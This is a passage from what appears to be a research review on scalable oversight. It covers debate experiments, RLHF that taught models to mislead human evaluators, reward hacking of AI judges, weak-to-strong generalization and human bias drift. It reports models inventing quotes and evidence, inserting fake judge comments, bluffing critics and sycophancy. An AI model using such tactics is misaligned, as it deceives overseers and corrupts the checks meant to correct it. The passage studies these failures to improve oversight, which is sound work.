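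| AI argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI argued, AI judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To vary the debaters' skill, Khan and colleagues had a model generate up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The second model couldn't see the story, so it chose without knowing which answer was right. Across 20 debaters of different strengths, G was larger and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. For consultants, however, selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones, so the judge became less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters.

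This is the best evidence that persuasive skill favours the truth in a debate, but Khan and colleagues tested the trend only with AI judges. Their human judges saw debaters of only one skill level. The researchers also controlled for some of the biases a debater might exploit. AI judges tended to prefer longer arguments and to favour a debater because of its position in the transcript, so the researchers limited the debates to 900 words and had the AI judges decide each one twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

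The truthful side also had an unusually strong case, because the answer was in the story and the debaters could prove that a quote was genuine. The paper points out that without verifiable quotes, a lying debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

Some evidence also suggests that sincerity helps. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, and takes this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions were subjective, so there were no right answers to test the claim against. A model that sincerely believes something false would presumably have the same advantage.

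### Four tactics in a detective debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a debater can gain by appealing to a judge's biases. They used AI to write debates about four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of a mystery website had tended to suspect them. The sides took turns setting out the facts, making accusations and giving rebuttals, without inventing evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and earned a small bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

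Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a tactic, for a total of 68 debates. The truthful side used the tactic in half of these versions and the lying side in the other half.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Gave a longer argument with an extra reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against a fact from its opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
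| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or false dilemma | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Together, the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people saw each one, and the four estimates are too close to rank.

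The 8.6 points are half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used a tactic (67%) and when the second speaker did (50%). When neither side used one, judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time, so using a tactic brought the first speaker no visible gain. Only 72 people saw these debates, so the 71% may be high by chance. Another possible explanation is that the tactics mainly helped the second speaker, who had the last word.

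The tactics helped the truthful and lying sides about equally. The paper's totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a tactic, 43% when the lying side did, and 51% when neither did. Average accuracy was therefore about the same with tactics as without them.

A tactic that both sides can use needn't make judges less accurate. Suppose a judge would pick the truthful side 70% of the time, and a tactic moves the judge by as much as Liu and colleagues estimate. Accuracy falls to 62% if only the lying side uses it, rises to 77% if only the truthful side does, and stays at 70% if both do and the effects cancel. The danger is that liars will use such tactics more or benefit more from them. That seems plausible, since a debater with good evidence has less need of jargon or a straw man, but this experiment gives no sign that lying debaters benefited more.

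### How far the result carries

When Liu and colleagues added a tactic to one side's speeches, they left the other side's speeches as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent's rebuttal never addressed the tactic. In a normal debate, the opponent could point out that an argument is a straw man or that a technical term means nothing. The experiment therefore shows that judges don't reliably discount these tactics on their own, but it provides little evidence about whether they would after an opponent had exposed them.

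Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it may not be a pure test of bias either. The longer argument included a second relevant reason and more facts from the story. A judge who can't read the story should give extra evidence some weight, so part of the shift may have been reasonable. Jargon is a cleaner test of bias because it added no evidence.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each one, and a debate passed only if at least one model switched its verdict towards the side using the tactic and none switched away. The researchers regenerated any debate that failed. The 8.6 points therefore come from tactics that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical piece of jargon might have a smaller effect. But training debaters to win also selects for whatever persuades a judge, so the screened debates may be closer to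 what training would produce. The researchers told the models which tactics to use, so we can't tell from this experiment how often debaters would learn them through training.

The debates were also very hard to judge. People were right only about 52% of the time overall, compared with 88% for Khan and colleagues' human judges, so the truthful side had almost no advantage for a tactic to overcome. The two results are compatible if biases matter most when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

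High confidence was also a better sign of accuracy in Khan and colleagues' study than in the detective debates. When that study's human judges read a finished debate and were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. In the detective debates, people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

### The first speaker's apparent advantage

Judges of the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was telling the truth and 59% of the time when it wasn't. The gap in accuracy was wider when neither side used a tactic, with judges right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

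If speaking first caused this difference, it would matter more than any of the four tactics. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves could explain it. The truthful side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The choice of story mattered a lot, since accuracy differed by 22 points between the trophy and briefcase stories even though the truthful side spoke second in both.

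Liu and colleagues treat speaking order as balanced because each order appears in two stories. But with only four stories, two easy ones could account for the whole difference between the two orders. Showing each debate in both orders to different people would separate the effect of order from that of the story, much as Khan and colleagues did with their AI judges.

### Do judges notice the tactics?

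Only 30% of the people who saw a tactic could say which side had used it, and 11% could name it. About 55% reported bias in debates with a tactic, but 49% also reported it in debates where the researchers had not added one.

People who correctly identified which side used the tactic chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Noticing the tactic may have protected the first group. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

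Even if noticing the tactic protected people from it, they weren't more accurate as a result. Those who identified the side using the tactic were right 52% of the time and everyone else 51%, which makes sense if half of the debaters using a tactic were telling the truth. Someone who distrusts every argument that sounds manipulative will reject some true conclusions. Knowing about a tactic beforehand didn't help either, since people who said they were familiar with it followed it as often as anyone else.

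Attending to the right evidence may help more. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference came from the necklace story, in which the culprit's high heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a retired colonel, wore a suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. In this story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In the quarterback story, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Telling judges to look for physical clues would therefore help only where those clues point to the truth.

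### Persuasion without an opponent

Current AI models are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after a text conversation. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted their views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

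AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

Debate is a different test because an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side, so a model that can greatly shift people's views in a conversation may gain nothing against a copy of itself. These experiments also measured agreement with policy positions, which have no answer key, so we can't use them to determine whether skill helps debaters more when they argue for the truth than when they argue for a falsehood. In both respects, they are closer to consultancy than to debate. Giving both debaters the same word limit, as Khan and colleagues did, also stops one side from winning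 by saying more.

The results still give reason to worry about debate, because the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Judges like these would depend on the opposing debater to expose false claims, and that debater would have to choose which ones to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 factual claims in an average conversation with the unrestricted AI. If refuting a claim takes more words than making it, a debater can make more false claims than its opponent has room to refute, even under equal word limits.

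The advantage of arguing for the truth may also shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests this after finding that the advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, though it also considers another explanation, that models may argue best for positions they are biased towards. Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend, but their judges were AI models and each debater faced an opponent who could quote the story.

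## Does training on a judge's verdicts enlarge the judge's errors?

In the detective debates, the researchers told the models which tactics to use. A model can also learn such tactics in training without being told to use them, because training makes it more likely to produce whatever earns a high score, including outputs that exploit weaknesses the judge already had.

### How selection finds errors

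The simplest way to optimise against a judge is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an error, and the error is fixed for each output, so the same judge would make the same mistake again. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero. If Q is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error, an output with score s has an expected error of

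s × E / (Q + E).

If quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any score is error on average. The best-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has a score of about 4.6, with 2.3 from quality and 2.3 from error. The judge is right on average across the 1,000 outputs but greatly overrates the winner. Choosing from only 10 outputs gives about 1.1 of each, so stronger selection increases both the quality and the error.

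If the standard deviation of the error is halved, the best of 1,000 has about 2.9 units of quality and 0.7 of error. Averaging four judges' scores would halve it, but only if their errors were independent.

Selection still improves quality in this example because the errors follow no pattern. If judges always overrate some feature, choosing from more outputs can lower the winner's quality. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a convincing false citation, which adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the quality. The highest-scoring of 10 outputs will almost never contain one. But a set of 1,000 will include at least one about 63% of the time, and an output with a false citation will then win even if its quality is only average. The winner's average quality rises from 1.1 with 10 outputs to 1.6 with 100, then falls to about 1.0 with 1,000.

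Training can keep adding false citations because the outputs that win in one round become more common in the next, whereas choosing from a fixed set can only find the false citations already there. If each round doubles the odds that an output contains a false citation, the share of outputs that do rises from 0.1% to about half after ten rounds and 94% after fourteen. A second false citation might then raise the score further, so the error can keep growing after the model has run out of ways to improve.

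Sycophancy, which RLHF can strengthen, is a milder case. Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and approves only answers that match their own. A model that knows 95% of the answers gets the most reward by always agreeing with the person, which makes it right only 80% of the time. Training has passed on the person's errors without adding any. But a model that learns to talk people into approving answers they would otherwise have rejected can add errors of its own.

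Early examples of models exploiting a reward were usually easy to spot by looking at what the model did. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) mention a boat in a video game that circled to hit the same target repeatedly, and a summariser that scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable text. They wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF could produce mistakes that people don't notice.

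### A test with human evaluators

The researchers trained small language models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had reliable answer keys, but the researchers didn't use them as the reward. For the passage task, they used one reward model trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and another trained on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

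They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programs. In a pilot study, they noticed that people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per passage question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had already screened out people who did badly or agreed blindly with the model in a practice phase.

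| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, so approval rose mostly because they became more persuasive. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

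We can also estimate where the extra approvals went by assuming that the models' accuracy didn't change. Each new approval of a wrong output would then raise both the approval rate and the error rate, while each new approval of a right one would raise the approval rate and lower the error rate. For programs, the two rates rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the other reward model, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. If evaluators had simply become more willing to approve everything, they would have approved more right outputs too, so training seems to have lowered their sensitivity.

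The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' output. They used the full three minutes for passages from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few people who were easily misled.

The outputs suggest how it happened. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it got better at inventing evidence. One argument about academic publishing contained made-up quotes with precise economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

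The trained model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. People who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and the model had become good at passing simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but people could see what was wrong with it.

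To test whether the flawed reward caused these changes, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. These models became more accurate, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Reinforcement learning produced misleading outputs when the reward had the same weaknesses as human judges, but that result isn't inevitable.

This is both error amplification and judge hacking, even though the models learned from a substitute for human judgment and never interacted with the human evaluators they misled.

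Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could spot flawed programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. It did little better than guessing. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had only a few minutes and no AI assistance. The experiment shows a problem that scalable oversight has to prevent, but it doesn't test whether any protocol prevents it.

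### Adding a critic to training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could protect a judge during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward instead of people. The judge here, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and supervised a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, on difficult competition-style mathematics. The judge got about 67% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The model in training started slightly below this and soon overtook it.

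The researchers compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The third source was the true answers, which the researchers used to estimate the best that training could achieve.

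The judge gave eight verdicts on each attempt, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. Averaging made the reward less noisy but did not remove the judge's systematic errors, which the solver could still exploit.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Reward rose, while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell |
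| Judge who read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts TP right and FP wrong solutions, and rejects TN wrong and FN right ones, this is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

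A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. For example, a judge who accepts 70 of 100 right solutions and 30 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.4. If persuasion leads the judge to accept 90 of the right solutions and 80 of the wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.85, but the judge's score falls to 0.14. In the baseline, the reward likewise rose while the judge became less reliable.

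The baseline solver's main trick, a crude one, was to add fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had received no training. A person would probably have noticed fake comments from the judge, but people have other blind spots that a model could learn to exploit.

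In debate, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. At the peak, debate led the baseline by only about two points, or 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed high under debate. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, and in the baseline the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

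The two-point lead is less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they call this figure overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs.

For debate, the researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and they used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the delay in hacking. It can't easily explain the higher peak, and the solver seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training without then starting to hack the way the baseline did. But training a solver alone at the slower rate would be a cleaner comparison.

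Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, apparently because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, led to a lower peak and a steeper decline.

An experiment with only a fifth of the training problems helps explain why models learn to hack the judge so easily. Models trained on true answers learned those problems faster but did worse on new ones. The baseline's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while the mathematics differs. If human errors are also similar across questions, a model might need only a few examples to learn to exploit them.

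### The critic can hack the judge too

A critic is rewarded for getting the judge to reject solutions, and it can exploit the judge's errors just as a solver can. In early experiments without word limits, the judge favoured length, so critiques became very long and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

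Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented padding, but they also left less room to explain subtle mistakes, so they may block some useful criticism. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players.

Even with limits, the critic wasn't honest. It often accepted solutions as correct early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions didn't change what it eventually learned, because it got no reward for doing so.

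Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard this as a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Because the developer keeps only the solver after training, they accept a dishonest critic if it leads to better solutions. They admit, though, that a critic demanding rejection in capital letters over a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" isn't what they had hoped for.

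A solver can learn from a judge who is being misled, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a bluffing critic cuts these figures to 40% and 20%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, so nobody should rely on its verdicts. But it still accepts right solutions twice as often as wrong ones, so training still pushes the solver in the right direction, though more weakly because the difference has shrunk from 50 points to 20. If the critic wins almost every time, as it did without word limits, the difference nearly disappears and the solver has little to learn from.

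Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotes from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Debate still protected accuracy better than the baseline did. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy further, almost to the level of debate with the stronger judge. Early experiments with the stronger judge had shown no benefit from a reply.

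The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but the reward overrode this instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. In another run with the weakened judge, both players were told to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable, but the solver still improved about as much as it had without the bad instructions. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead might behave differently from one prompted to do so.

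Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that study, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the setup. The model had nearly mastered the problems before training began, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Word limits may also explain the difference, since Kenton and colleagues' own critics took over without them. Both studies show that debate can improve the solver while its critic misleads the judge. Carro and colleagues, who review both, call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

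A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may also struggle to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic directly for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. A judge that rarely changes its verdict would limit how much a better critic could help.

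### Does the critic need training?

Debate training is expensive and unstable, so it would be useful to know whether an ordinary critic works just as well. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) studied this without training any models. For each question, an AI model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker AI judge scored every combination. The researchers used these scores to calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both chose their best attempts.

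If a player draws n attempts at random from a pool of N and keeps the best, the attempt ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution's chance of being chosen rises from 2% to 18%, while the 25th's falls to 0.03%. The critic selects in the same way, but favours critiques that lower the solver's score. The solver then chooses among its solutions by how well they score after criticism.

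Choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming problems, as in the false-citation example, but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Adding a critic reduced over-fitting to the judge on the programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Letting the critic choose its best attempts made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks.

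A round of replies raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Some of the gains could have come from the extra text, so the researchers compared debate with giving the solver more tokens to think with. Debate did better on programs and puzzles but worse on proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver, because debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline in their early experiments. The two results could both be right. Choosing from 10 or 20 attempts is a weak test of a fixed critic, while a long training run gives the solver time to find arguments that the critic can't answer. Arcadia Alignment also optimised each question separately, so its method can't find a trick that works across many questions, as the one that came to dominate Kenton and colleagues' baseline did. Its main experiments used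 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

Kenton and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate without any training helps only when the critic can classify answers better than the judge can.

All these results on debate training and selection come from AI judges and tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. We don't know whether a critic would protect human judges as well, or whether it would help on questions about values, where an objection can sound strong but no fact can settle it. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on such questions. People would also be further removed from individual verdicts in the future training that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, where people write the rules of debate and audit the results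 while AI judges provide the rewards.

### Can a student outgrow its supervisor's errors?

The solvers in these experiments searched for outputs that a judge would accept. A model can also learn from a judge by copying its verdicts on a fixed set of examples, as a reward model does. It then has less opportunity to find the judge's mistakes, and if it has already learned something about the subject, it may not copy all of those mistakes.

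Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for human supervisors and the larger one for a future AI that knows more than they do. To measure success, they calculated the share of the performance gap that the larger model, or student, recovered:

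(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and large students recovered little of the gap when their supervisors were very small. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

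The students did copy some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but these students often agreed noticeably more. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on the reward data and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited examples, a student trained simply to match the labels should copy its supervisor perfectly.

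Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Copying fell further when the training objective included a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But none of the methods tested worked in every setting, and the added term sometimes made results worse.

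Later theory explains how a student can do better than its labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in simple mathematical models that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for features the teacher can't capture. The student can also make up for a teacher that has fitted noise in its own data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists another explanation from earlier work, that training ends before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors.

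In these accounts, the student benefits from differences between itself and the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up right 75% of the time. It looks for the explanation in knowledge that one has and the other lacks. If both make the same mistake, the student has no way to correct the label, and rewarding it for trusting its own answer would reinforce the mistake.

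*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the student depends on a good supervisor and should not be trained too much on that supervisor's labels. Removing the wrong labels isn't a complete solution, because the questions that remain may be too easy. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that this could leave strong models worse at hard questions. Their method improves both the labels and the questions, and on two sets of mathematics problems some models recovered the entire performance gap.

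Students may copy human errors more readily than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues suspect that language models have difficulty imitating another model's mistakes, which would explain why the largest students copied the fewest. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so they might learn systematic human errors very easily. In initial experiments with different types of error, students recovered less of the performance gap when the supervisor's mistakes were easier to imitate.

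RLHF uses both kinds of learning. The reward model copies, and the model trained against it searches. Burns and colleagues tested only the reward model, which closed especially little of the gap. A reward model that has closed a tenth of the gap still makes most of the errors that better labels would have removed, and the second model can exploit them.

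## Do human standards drift when people judge with AI over many rounds?

In the training experiments, the judge mostly stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it, but people who judge AI work for months will probably change too. Their criteria may shift as they see more outputs, and their judgement may move towards that of an assistant they use every day. The next model then learns from verdicts that the last one influenced, so even a small drift could carry over from one generation of models to the next.

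Some drift is just learning. Someone who has graded 200 programs should have better standards than someone who has graded two. Drift is harmful when it makes verdicts less accurate, which is hard to detect without an answer key.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The standard task was to extract named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

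The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they often worked them out only by grading. One participant said "it's hard to know until you see it". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them began by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

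Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake looks like learning. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to classify, because the original rule may have been too strict, or the developers may have got used to the model's mistakes and lowered their standard to what it could manage. The study had no answer key, so we can't tell which. Sticking to a standard isn't always better. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

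In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds, and their standards drifted while they continued to disagree. They merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible. This is worrying because a model can easily learn to supply more references.

### A small bias that a model enlarged

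*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that people's judgement moves towards an AI's. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65.3% of new arrays.

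Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier as an adviser. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. Before working with the classifier, this group had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, they chose it in 56.3% of their first answers, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it to arrays before seeing its advice on them.

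In a parallel experiment, people took the classifier's place. They saw the original group's answers and then judged new arrays, choosing "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the original group. Their answers then became the advice for a new group. The researchers also mislabeled the advice for two further groups, telling one that the classifier's answers came from a person and the other that the people's answers came from an AI.

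| Adviser | What people were told | Average rise in "more sad" answers | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | It was an AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | It was a person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | It was an AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | It was a person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

People were much more willing to change an answer immediately when advice was labeled as coming from an AI, regardless of its actual source. The bias they learned over time depended on both the label and the advice itself.

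Groups of people can amplify biases even without AI. *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues) found that passing decisions through a network of people amplified motivational biases, which come from what people want to be true.

The classifier enlarged the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every array sad, because always answering "sad" is the best way to predict random labels when 53% of them are "sad". The people's labels fell between these two cases, since they were right only 63% of the time.

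The random errors in the labels averaged out but the bias remained, and the classifier applied it far more consistently than people had. The classifier was also slightly more accurate than the people who labeled its training data (66% against 63%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

People working alone learned to correct their bias. The original group chose "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block and 51.9% after that. In the later group, the biased classifier reversed this learning.

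An accurate AI can help people learn. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and worked with each of three simple algorithms for 30 trials. One was always right, one was noisy, and one overestimated by about 25 points. With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The accurate and biased algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Someone who drifts towards a biased assistant may therefore not realise it.

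### Does the change outlast the assistant?

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts. We can't learn this from many other experiments, because they measure people's choices while the advice is in front of them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments of this type with 782 people, who chose character traits to match photographs of strangers. Advice that followed gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias.

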